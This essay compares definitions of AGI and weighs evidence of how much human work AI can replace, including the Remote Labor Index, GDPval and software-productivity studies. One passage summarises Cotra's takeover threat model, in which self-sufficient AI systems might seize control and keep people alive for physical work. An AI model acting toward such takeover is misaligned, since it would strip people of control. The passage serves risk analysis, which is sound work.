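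Defenders of AlphaZero add, fairly, that brains also replay experiences, often unconsciously, so nobody knows how many games a grandmaster has really played. But replay can't account for a gap this large, because to match AlphaZero a grandmaster would have to play or replay a full game every 24 seconds, day and night, for thirty years.

The dispute matters beyond chess because a program can practise in simulation without being given the rules. EfficientZero, a later program, built its own model of each Atari video game from about two hours of play, then practised inside that model. Whether it learned from two hours of play or far more depends on whether that practice counts.

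Chollet's formula supports the first side, but for a bad reason. It measures a program's length and ignores its running time. Given the rules, a very short program can play perfect chess by checking every possible continuation, although it would not finish choosing its first move in the lifetime of the universe. By this measure, anyone who knows the rules already has nearly the whole solution, so *P* is close to 1 and AlphaZero had almost nothing left to learn.

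Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the same problem to the standard mathematical theories of information, in which computation alone cannot add meaningfully to the information one starts with. By that reasoning, AlphaZero should have learned almost nothing, because its rules and training procedure are both short. Yet training produced a large network that plays better than any person. They argue that the theories go wrong by assuming an observer with unlimited computing power.

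Their alternative, which they call epiplexity, is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. A rough estimate is the area between a network's error curve during training and the curve's final level. They illustrate the idea with Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited computing power can just apply the rules, but a limited one does better to learn about the shapes that form and travel across the grid, and can end up learning more structure than the rules contain.

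Self-play can therefore teach a limited learner a great deal without giving it any new information about the world. AlphaZero had very little outside experience and an enormous amount of practice, and it seems best to report a separate number for each. Which number matters depends on the task. Chess has exact rules, so simulated games are as good as real ones and require only computing. Nobody has an exact simulator of a frightened patient, and a trainee nurse who practised extensively on an inaccurate one could learn the wrong habits.

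The foundation's games use the first number. An action is a move that affects the game. *ARC-AGI-3* doesn't count reasoning steps or tool calls as actions, so a model could simulate a million moves before making one.

### Where the count begins

The insurance office's model needed only six examples because it had already been pretrained. A network with the same design but random initial parameters would learn nothing useful from those six, so anyone measuring learning efficiency has to state the model's starting point.

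How fast people learn also depends on what they already know. A Spanish speaker may learn Portuguese in a few months while a Korean speaker takes two years, but this doesn't show which of them is better at learning languages. A fair test would use a language equally unfamiliar to both.

Following this logic, Chollet says people and machines should be compared on tasks both can learn, at a fixed level of skill both can reach. In theory the formula can correct for different priors, but measuring priors fully is impractical, so he recommends comparing only learners that start with similar ones. To describe people's priors, he relies on Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology that holds that infants are born with basic expectations about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and space. He designed the ARC puzzles to require only these priors, which is why they contain no words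 or familiar symbols.

A language model brings far more than that to a test, and its developer may not know exactly what. While testing Google's Gemini 3, the foundation found that the model's reasoning used the correct colours for the numbers in ARC puzzles, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. The designers of the new games tried to make them unlike existing video games and unlike one another. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This check is a practical counterpart to the formula's *G*, since it uses program length to estimate how much solving one task helps with another.

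Even with perfect records of a model's training, it would be hard to decide what to control for. Chollet wants to control for knowledge about the world but not for knowledge about how to learn, because he considers the latter to be intelligence itself. Pretraining seems to produce both. It gives a model facts about insurance, which should count as priors, and a general ability to work out a code from a few cases, which arguably should not. Chollet concedes that the distinction is partly subjective.

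It is reasonable to compare an adult with a pretrained model on an unfamiliar task, or a child's whole upbringing with a network's whole training. Comparing an adult's driving lessons with all of a self-driving system's training data leaves out the eighteen years in which the adult learned what roads and pedestrians are. For AGI, the first comparison is closer to the foundation's wording, which concerns acquiring new skills.

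### A formula that nobody can compute

Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, objects that the mathematics does not work as a measurement. No program can calculate the length of the shortest program for every task, or even estimate it to within a fixed margin of error. That length also depends on the programming language. Suppose *G* is 1/100 in one language, because the missing part takes 1 bit and the whole solution takes 100. In another language, every program might have to begin with the same million bits of preamble. The fraction then becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is close to 1, so a task that required almost no generalisation in the first language appears to require nearly the maximum in the second.

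This is a serious flaw in the formula, and careful choice of a language would only partly repair it. But Chollet did not expect anyone to compute the exact value. He hoped that researchers would build computable approximations, and offered the formula as a "North Star" rather than the one true definition of intelligence. Gurevich doubts that the mathematics is essential to Chollet's approach. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* defines the ratio in words, as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience and prior knowledge required, and notes that it can be quantified in different ways. If two learners start with the same knowledge, take the same lessons and reach the same standard, one can rank them by counting lessons, whatever the programming language. The ranking becomes unreliable when their prior knowledge differs, as it does in most comparisons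 between people and machines.

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, raised a different doubt when Gurevich asked him about Chollet's model. Valiant asked which real-world phenomenon the model describes, since people use "intelligence" for many things. One answer is the difference between an apprentice who needs to see a joint cut once and one who needs to see it ten times. This difference is only part of what people mean by intelligence, but it is real and worth measuring.

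### Human learning is specialised

The foundation measures general intelligence against human learning, but there are good reasons, some of them from Chollet himself, to doubt that human learning is very general. People shown a few dots can find at a glance a route through them that is close to the shortest, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than they would by following a very simple rule. They are good at two-dimensional puzzles, worse at three-dimensional ones and almost unable to solve four-dimensional ones. Chollet compares the mind to the human body, which can climb Everest and play basketball but could not survive in most of the universe.

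In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because writing a program that beats him is not particularly hard. They say people seem general to themselves because they can't see their own blind spots. They therefore call Chollet's definition inconsistent, since it treats as general something he admits is general only in a limited sense.

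Yann LeCun, one of those authors, had already argued about this in public with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that Hassabis accused LeCun of "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but held that a brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of any of these. Their answer is especially strong against a definition based on sample efficiency, which is supposed to measure how much data a system needs, because Hassabis assumes the system has enough.

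But the objection applies more to the word "general" than to the definition. The foundation's standard is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, which is clear enough even if human skills are a tiny fraction of all possible ones. However, it gives a machine no credit for quickly learning things that people can't learn at all, such as finding its way around in four dimensions. Goldfeder and colleagues would give credit for important skills of that kind. They propose aiming for AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and also fill the gaps in human ability. Like Chollet, they would measure how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. They argue that this gives a clear metric, whereas a definition based on performance requires an ever-growing list of tests.

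### The fast learner who knows nothing

A machine that learns very well might still not know how to prepare a tax return. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, accepts this as a feature of AGI. The AI Corner's *Ilya Sutskever’s New Playbook for AGI* describes his idea of AGI as a superintelligent fifteen-year-old who can learn any job extremely fast but does not arrive "preloaded with every skill". *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q* complains that such descriptions skip the question of how to build such a system. They do, but a definition only has to make clear what would count as success.

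A learner that knew nothing could not learn quickly, because learning from examples requires assumptions about how they relate to unseen cases. Chollet argues that people learn efficiently because of their inborn assumptions. The objection is more useful when applied to a learner that has good general assumptions but has not learned a trade. The obvious reply is to teach it one. Chollet's formula also includes the skill a learner reaches, so one that never became competent would score zero.

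Teaching a machine with human sample efficiency may still take a long time, because feedback on some tasks comes slowly. An actuary who prices a pension finds out decades later whether the estimate was right. The machine would need to see about as many of those outcomes as a person does, and thinking faster would not make them come sooner.

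## Where the two definitions disagree, and what each is useful for

The fast learner without a trade is one of several imaginary systems that the two definitions classify differently.

| System | Labour-substitution definition | Sample-efficiency definition |
|---|---|---|
| A collection of narrow programs that together do every existing job | AGI | Not AGI |
| A learner as quick as a bright teenager, but untrained and costly to run | Not AGI yet | AGI |
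| A system that does all current jobs but cannot learn one invented tomorrow | AGI, for now | Not AGI |
| An efficient learner that forgets everything after each session | Not AGI, though useful for some work | Depends on how long the skill takes to learn |

### The reasons for the verdicts

The first hypothetical system is a collection of ten thousand programs, one for each occupation, none of which can do another's work. Like MIRI's Kludge AI, it meets the labour definition as long as the programs can work together without human managers. It fails the learning definition because no program can learn anything outside its own trade. However, one of the occupations is machine-learning engineer. If a customer wanted something new, the engineering program could build another program to do it, and the collection as a whole would have acquired a skill. It would still fail the learning definition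 if the new program needed a million recorded examples to learn what an apprentice picks up from a few hundred.

The second system meets the sample-efficiency definition if it could eventually learn any skill that people learn, because that definition is based on how much experience a system needs, regardless of the expense. It does not meet the charter's definition because it cannot yet do anyone's job. Being able to learn a job is not enough, just as a hospital would not put a school-leaver in charge of a ward because they could learn nursing. Once trained, the system might satisfy the charter but cost too much to satisfy the survey definitions. Copying it would spread the cost of training but would not reduce the cost of running each copy. At $500 an hour, 4,000 hours of lessons cost $2 million, or $200 a copy if the owner makes 10,000 copies, but each copy still costs $500 an hour to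 run.

Whether the third system counts as AGI under the labour definition depends on the date of the list of jobs. The system can do everything on today's list. If each year 2% of the work it can do is replaced by new kinds of work that it cannot do, then after 35 years it can do less than half of all paid work. At 5% a year, this takes 14 years. It is also debatable whether such a system could exist, because many current jobs involve learning new things. A solicitor, for example, has to learn each new client's affairs.

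The fourth system would do well on ARC Prize's games, which take less than a session to learn and finish. But the foundation's definition covers learning "any skill a human can", including playing the violin, and a system that started again every morning would never get far with that. So it could pass the foundation's test without meeting the foundation's definition of AGI. An employer could use it for tasks that a newcomer picks up in an hour, but not for jobs that take months to learn.

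Real models have resembled this last case most closely. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, written in 2026 before GPT-6 Astra appeared, listed learning from more than about a week's worth of experience among the things that models did worse than almost all people. A notebook would help the forgetful learner, so we have to decide whether to judge the learner alone or together with its notebook. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend judging the whole system, including any built-in tools. They acknowledge the drawback that a model's apparent intelligence then depends partly on its harness, the software that carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. They compare this to concluding that people become more intelligent when handed a calculator.

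### "Consensus but wrong"

In autumn 2024 ARC Prize listed two definitions of AGI on its website. It labelled the first, "a system that can automate the majority of economically valuable work", "Consensus but wrong". It preferred the second, "a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve open-ended problems", mainly because of Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence. ARC Prize also said that progress towards AGI had stalled, and that without AGI there would never be systems able to invent and discover alongside people.

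The foundation has since softened its wording. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* now calls the economic definition "a useful goal" but "an incorrect measure of intelligence". This claim is easier to defend, but it is a much weaker objection, because someone who wants to know when machines will be able to do most jobs can agree with it and still use the charter's definition.

One argument for defining AGI by the labour it can replace is that some of the most important consequences of AI don't depend on how it learns. For example, Holden Karnofsky uses standard models of economic growth to argue that PASTA, his term for AI that automates research, could make growth explosive. At present a richer economy cannot quickly produce more researchers, because it takes more than twenty years to raise and educate one. Automated researchers would remove this limit. Suppose productivity takes twenty years to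 double, and the economy then pays for twice as many automated researchers, who make discoveries twice as fast. The next doubling takes ten years and the one after that takes five, so in theory infinitely many doublings fit into forty years.

Physical limits would intervene long before that, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each doubling requires twice as much research as the last, because the easy discoveries come first, every doubling takes twenty years and growth stays steady. But neither version of the calculation includes sample efficiency. People who fear losing control of such an economy would have as much reason to fear it whether the machines had learned from ten examples or ten billion.

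ARC Prize answers that research itself may require efficient learning. When it launched in June 2024, it argued that AI without general learning would remain "rate-limited by the human general intelligence in the loop". The reasoning is that discoveries are made where there is little data. A chemist working on a new class of compound may have results from only a dozen experiments, because nobody has done more. A system that needed a million examples would have to leave this work to people, and the number of researchers would again depend on how many people the economy could educate.

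This is a good argument in fields where each result is slow or expensive, such as drug trials. It is weaker in mathematics, where a program can check proofs, so a system can make up for slow learning with a huge number of attempts. How much research resembles each field is a factual question. Even if most of it resembles drug trials, and automating innovation therefore requires efficient learning, the economic definition would not be wrong for people interested in the innovation.

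### DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) tries to include both performance and learning in one definition. It separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can do. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults with the relevant skill, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Each level can apply to a narrow system or a general one. The paper rates Deep Blue as Exceptional but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as an Emerging AGI. The September 2025 revision still lists Competent AGI as "not yet achieved".

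Morris and colleagues require a general system to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as knowing when to ask for help and learning new skills. They consider learning new skills essential because no developer can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. However, a system's level depends on its performance on most tasks, and they leave open whether any particular task should be compulsory. The system that does all current jobs but cannot learn new ones might therefore qualify as an Exceptional AGI on a strict count of tasks. They also do not specify how much experience a system may use to learn a skill, which is the main thing the sample-efficiency definition specifies.

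Their scheme captures more of the labour definition. It compares machines with skilled adults, and as Todd notes, employers do not fill most jobs with people chosen at random. It also covers valuable abilities that may have no clear price, such as artistic creativity, which Morris and colleagues think OpenAI's definition could miss. But it does not require physical work and has no criterion for cost.

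"Levels of AGI" places OpenAI's definition at the Exceptional level. It places Murray Shanahan's definition, a system that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human, two levels lower at Competent. That definition comes from his 2015 book *The Technological Singularity*. OpenAI's placement depends heavily on how one reads "outperform humans". If a machine only has to beat the typical worker, Competent would be closer, so the gap is weak evidence that the learning definition is easier to meet. Shanahan's wording also doesn't require the machine to learn from as few examples as a person.

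### Ten abilities and one score

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they borrowed from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. They chose ten broad abilities, made each worth 10 points, and adapted human tests to score two OpenAI models.

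| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

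In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still gave only these two totals, so the scheme has no published score for Astra. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 with a good harness would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, but below 100%.

Several of the tests measure learning. Long-term memory storage covers retaining new information, such as a colleague's name or a new format for a balance sheet. On-the-spot reasoning includes 4 points for working out underlying rules and 1 for adapting to an unstated rule from feedback. Together these parts make up 15 of the 100 points. GPT-5 scored 2 of those 15 and 55 of the other 85. Its total of 57 therefore mostly reflects what it already knew or could do, and the 2 is a better measure of its ability to learn.

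By the same arithmetic, the imaginary system that could not learn but did everything else perfectly would score at least 85. The superb learner that had not yet been taught any facts, reading or mathematics could lose 30 points for those alone and score at most 70. An employer who needed work done this week would probably also rank the first system higher. But teaching could raise the second system's score to 100, while the first system's score would not change.

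*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the scores at all, because strength in one ability can hide the absence of another. Multiplying GPT-5's ten scores together instead would give zero, because it scored zero for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They say a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend reporting all ten scores. They also warn that developers can use a strength to disguise a weakness, for example by giving a model a huge context window in place of lasting memory. This works for a while but becomes expensive, and it fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

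A second problem is that tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in machines. Aguilera Briones points out that decades of use with humans make a test repeatable, but do not show that a machine's score means what a person's would. For example, someone who can recite a long list of words probably has a good memory in general, but a model that has the list in its context window may not.

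DeepMind's more recent scheme does not combine results into a single score. Burnell and colleagues list ten mental faculties, including learning, and would compare a system on each with a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. Poor learning would therefore be visible even in a system that scored above the median on the other nine. They have not published scores for any model, and they say good tests of learning are among those still missing. Their comparison group is also less demanding than skilled workers, since a machine could draft contracts better than most adults in that sample and still be worse than any lawyer.

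None of these schemes measures how much paid work a system can do. Hendrycks and colleagues say theirs concerns "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and they use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They also object to equating AGI with profit, since the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly considered defining AGI by a threshold of $100 billion in profit. Burnell and colleagues likewise say that tests of mental faculties cannot replace tests on real work, which better predict economic effects.

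### Choosing a definition for a purpose

An economist who wants to know which jobs machines could take over, and at what price, needs the labour definition with a list of jobs as of a stated date. Even a very capable system may change little by itself. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that a technology transforms society only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the economy and leads to complementary inventions. The economist also needs the learning definition to work out what happens to displaced workers. They can move into newly invented occupations and stay there for years if machines learn new jobs slowly, but machines that learn as fast as people do could enter those occupations at the same time.

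The sample-efficiency definition is the better guide for researchers who study intelligence, for the reasons Chollet gave. A profile of a machine's separate faculties can help explain why it learns well or badly.

Neither definition gives good warning to someone judging risk. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an AI able to engineer a pandemic pathogen, or to run sophisticated attacks on power grids, might arrive before AGI. Such a system might be unable to do a receptionist's job and slow to learn it. Aguilera Briones adds that a definition meant to trigger precautions should do so early, even if that causes some false alarms, but that false alarms would be a serious fault in a definition used to decide whether a company has kept a contract.

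Todd's solution is to stop arguing about AGI and name the capabilities that matter. Todd proposes six milestones, and judged in 2026 that AI had reached none of them:

- automating coding
- automating AI research and development
- doing most economically important remote work, at no more than the cost of a skilled person
- automating scientific research
- automating the production of what AI itself needs, such as chips and solar panels
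- doing most economically important tasks, including physical ones, more efficiently than people

The list is useful because it separates events that could happen years apart. For example, AI might automate its own development before it could do most other jobs. But all six milestones concern work, so someone interested in learning would have to add another, such as mastering an unfamiliar job as quickly as a new recruit does.

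Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI could take over the world, prefers a single, more extreme milestone. In January 2026 Cotra proposed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that forecasters watch for "a completely self-sufficient AI population". These AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, make chips from it and operate the robots that did all this. They would also have to find substitutes when materials ran short, so a system that could do every current job but learn nothing new would eventually fail.

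This definition requires people to have actually put AI in charge of the machinery, not just that AI could run it. Cotra considers this an advantage, since AI companies and chipmakers would probably automate their own operations as soon as they could. The milestone is also directly connected to the danger, because AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. But they might take control earlier and keep people alive to do physical work, so Cotra warns against waiting for the milestone before taking precautions. The milestone may also be hard to recognise. Cotra expects a period in which people still do a few tasks and nobody can tell how hard those people would be to replace.

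## How much human work AI can replace now

Researchers can test AI on projects that someone has already paid a person to do, and ask whether a client would accept the result. They can't yet test whether AI could keep its own power stations running. The broadest test of paid work is the Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports for the model of that name.

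### Real projects and human judges

Most of the projects came from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 experienced freelancers there and bought samples of their past work. They added some digital work from elsewhere, discarded unsuitable projects and kept 240. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

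An agent receives the brief and the files and works alone. Three people then compare its work with the professional's, and each decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. A project passes if a majority find that the agent did at least as well as the professional. The judges do not use a checklist, because early trials showed that an agent could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

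Judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of their reliability than it seems. Because nearly every project failed in 2025, two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would have agreed about 94% of the time. A better reason to trust the 2025 results is that Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every pass and re-examined a random sample of 50 projects, finding none that the judges had wrongly failed.

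A typical freelancer would probably not score 100% on this test. The professional's version of each project is one that succeeded, and another freelancer with the same brief would sometimes do worse. The score also weights all projects equally, whether they are small logos or large building designs. Manus, the best agent of 2025, completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth only $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%.

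### From crude failures to subtler ones

| Results published | Model | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported Fable 5's July score as 16.1%, slightly above the figure the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives. Some of the improvement by July came from better harnesses rather than better models. Agents had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised each draft before the first agent submitted it.

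In 2025 many of the failures were crude. About 36% of the agents' deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupt or unusable files. Some videos ran for eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes, and in one set of architectural pictures the house looked different from one view to the next.

Fable 5's failures were less obvious. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was far better than those of earlier AI models, but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for professional work. GPT-5.5 failed in a more worrying way when a client wanted a bathroom redesigned. It supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model the picture supposedly showed was malformed.

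The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges had passed 6.25%. A judge has to inspect the 3D file itself to catch the fake bathroom picture, and agents are still weak at using 3D software. An agent that cannot check a competitor's work this way probably cannot check its own, so a client who hires one still needs a person to review what it delivers.

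Surprisingly, agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. They took minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would have taken a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a game by playing it, which skilled professionals do quickly. An agent that can do a full day's programming work may therefore fail at a task that takes someone in another profession an hour.

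### Work outside the index

The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, open-ended contracts, and work that requires a team or conversation with the client, such as project management and tutoring. They also excluded work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking. Mobile apps are missing because the judges' software could not display them, and most legal work is missing for privacy reasons.

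Most of these exclusions probably make the index easier for AI than remote work as a whole, but excluding articles, business writing and advertising copy makes it harder. The index omits them because AI could already do many of those projects in 2025, and including them would have raised every agent's score. Because of these exclusions, 41.3% is not an estimate of the share of remote work that AI can do.

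### Tests of office work

AI did much better in 2025 on a test made up mainly of documents, spreadsheets and presentations. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) asked professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. Other experts then compared unlabelled work from a model and a professional. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons, and the top model in later results reached roughly 74%.

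Patwardhan and colleagues also considered a professional who lets such a model try a task, reviews the result and does the task personally if the result is poor. If the task takes seven hours and a review takes one, a model that succeeds 47.6% of the time reduces the professional's average time per task to about 4.7 hours, and one that succeeds 74% of the time reduces it to about 2.8. Either model saves a lot of labour, but the professional must still be able to do the task alone.

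AutomationBench tests whether agents can use software tools to complete multi-step workflows, according to LLM Stats' *AutomationBench*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 18.1% for its previous model. The best score in Anthropic's November table is 53.9%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with Fable 5.2 just behind at 51.4%. Progress has been fast, but these scores suggest that a business handing its workflows to agents would need to plan for many failures.

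### Finishing a project and holding a job

How a 41.3% success rate affects jobs depends on how the successes are spread across fields. If Fable 5.2 completed every project in two-fifths of the fields and none in the rest, it could replace all the freelancers in those fields. If it completed two-fifths of the projects in every field, it would replace hardly anyone, because people would have to check all its work and redo most of it. The successes of 2025 were between these extremes, clustered in audio editing, image creation, report writing and simple data visualisation.

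Even a perfect score would leave much of an employee's work untested. In 2025 the agents' instructions included "Do not ask any questions". This was fair because Mazeika and colleagues had chosen projects with complete briefs, but few employees receive such briefs. An office manager told that "the Henderson thing is a mess" has to find out what that refers to, who is annoyed and whether it matters more than the payroll. GDPval's tasks also come with their full context, and models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues supplied less of it.

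Judges in both tests could also see a professional's version of the same work. An employer normally has only one version, so a plausible but faulty report is more likely to get through. A bookkeeper who enters an invoice twice in March may discover the mistake in June, correct the accounts and change how she files invoices. Neither the index nor GDPval can show whether an agent would do the same, because both end when it submits its work. Benjamin Mann's trial period of one to three months would show this.

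### More code, but few more finished products

Software companies were among the first to adopt AI heavily, so they offer the best evidence of what happens when a real workforce uses it. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company. Among the 564 who were active for at least three months, average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

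The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that the company later reversed stayed flat. But AI may not explain the whole increase. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. They consider the company an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools. Even there, output in code projects begun before 2022 rose by only about 12%, too little to distinguish from chance.

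Reviewers struggled to keep up with about twice as many pull requests each. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%. The flat reversal rate suggests that the extra code did not cause many immediate breakdowns. It is weaker evidence about problems that develop slowly, such as a growing body of code that nobody at the company understands well enough to change.

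The gains from AI appear much smaller when measured in finished products rather than code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted AI tools with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Developers who used every kind of tool, including agents that work without supervision, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They saved 180% more sets of changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more finished versions of software.

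Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes and deciding when a product is ready. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and this human work at 0.25. At an elasticity of zero, the two would combine in fixed proportions, and the higher the elasticity, the more easily one can make up for a shortage of the other.

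A simplified version of their model shows how strong a limit this is. Let *X* be the amount of code and *H* the amount of human work on the later stages, with both equal to 1 before AI. If the two have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *X* rises to 2.8, the 180% increase, and *H* stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. With an infinite amount of code it would rise by 26%, so better code-writing has already delivered nearly all the gain it can. But if the capacity of the later stages also doubled, output would be 2.27 times its original level. A small increase in finished software is therefore poor evidence that AI's future effect will be small, because the effect could grow quickly once AI takes over the stages that limit output.

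There are signs that AI is starting to review code. Among the developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% had used AI to help them understand pull requests or guide their reviews. Only 13% to 23% had let it write review comments on its own. Another bottleneck lies outside software companies. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in several of the main app stores but no increase in the total use of new apps. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people have not found them yet.

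Effects on the freelance market had also been modest by early 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a University of California study of 49,610 Upwork freelancers, which found that demand fell by about 7% in the work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' prices became better predictors of who got hired, and their qualifications and ratings became worse ones. The data end in March 2026, before most of the improvement on the Remote Labor Index. In November OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work, and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours.

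### AI revenue and human pay

Another way to judge how much work AI has replaced is to compare what customers pay for AI with what employers pay people. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing, or $68 billion at an annual rate. Workers in the 44 American occupations in GDPval earn about $3 trillion a year, and Anthropic's worldwide revenue is about 2.3% of that. World output is well over $100 trillion a year and workers receive roughly half of it, so world labour income is probably around $60 trillion. Anthropic's revenue is about 0.1% of that.

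Revenue could greatly understate how much work AI replaces, because AI is often much cheaper than people. An agent's attempt at a project on the 2025 index cost $2.34 on average, compared with $633 for the professional's work. If a client switched from the professional to an agent at those prices, AI revenue would rise by less than 0.4% of the freelancer's lost pay. Price cuts widen the gap because the same amount of work then brings in less money. Fable 5.2, for example, costs 20% less per token than its predecessor.

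But much of the revenue comes from customers who have replaced nobody. The software company that He and colleagues studied was spending $856 per developer each month on Anthropic's coding tool by April 2026, up from $42 the previous July. Over roughly the same period, its pool of code reviewers grew by half. That spending counts as AI revenue, even though the tool complemented developers more than it replaced them. Revenue also comes from people who ask a chatbot for recipes or holiday ideas and would never have hired anyone to help.

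These errors are too large and uncertain to cancel out, so the ratio cannot measure how much human work AI has replaced. But it does make it implausible that Anthropic's models already do half of the world's paid work, because the company would then be charging about one four-hundredth of what people earn for the same work. Including other AI companies would not change this conclusion unless their combined revenue were many times Anthropic's.

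### How far AI meets each version of the definition

AI is therefore far from meeting a definition based on actual adoption. It also falls well short of Grace and colleagues' survey definitions, which require machines to be better and cheaper than people at everything. The best model still fails at more than half of the index's projects. Cost can also be an obstacle. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. At a success rate of 15.8%, that is up to $949 per acceptable result, plus the cost of having someone pick out the acceptable ones, compared with the $633 the professionals charged on average.

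OpenAI's charter sets a less demanding standard, since its definition covers only "most economically valuable work". GDPval could support the claim that AI has reached this level for well-specified office tasks, but it counts ties as successes, while the charter requires systems to outperform people. The charter also requires systems to be "highly autonomous", and an agent that needs an expert to write its instructions and check its results is not. On the index's longer projects, even the best model matches or beats the professional less than half the time.

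AI comes closest to passing Nils Nilsson's employment test, which measures the fraction of jobs machines can do acceptably. The fraction is probably above zero for freelance work made up of short, self-contained projects, such as making simple advertisements or separating the vocals from a recording. The index can't be used to calculate this fraction, because an agent that completes many of the projects in a field may still be too unreliable to take over anyone's job. For the same reason, it can't firmly establish whether AI passes Mann's test.

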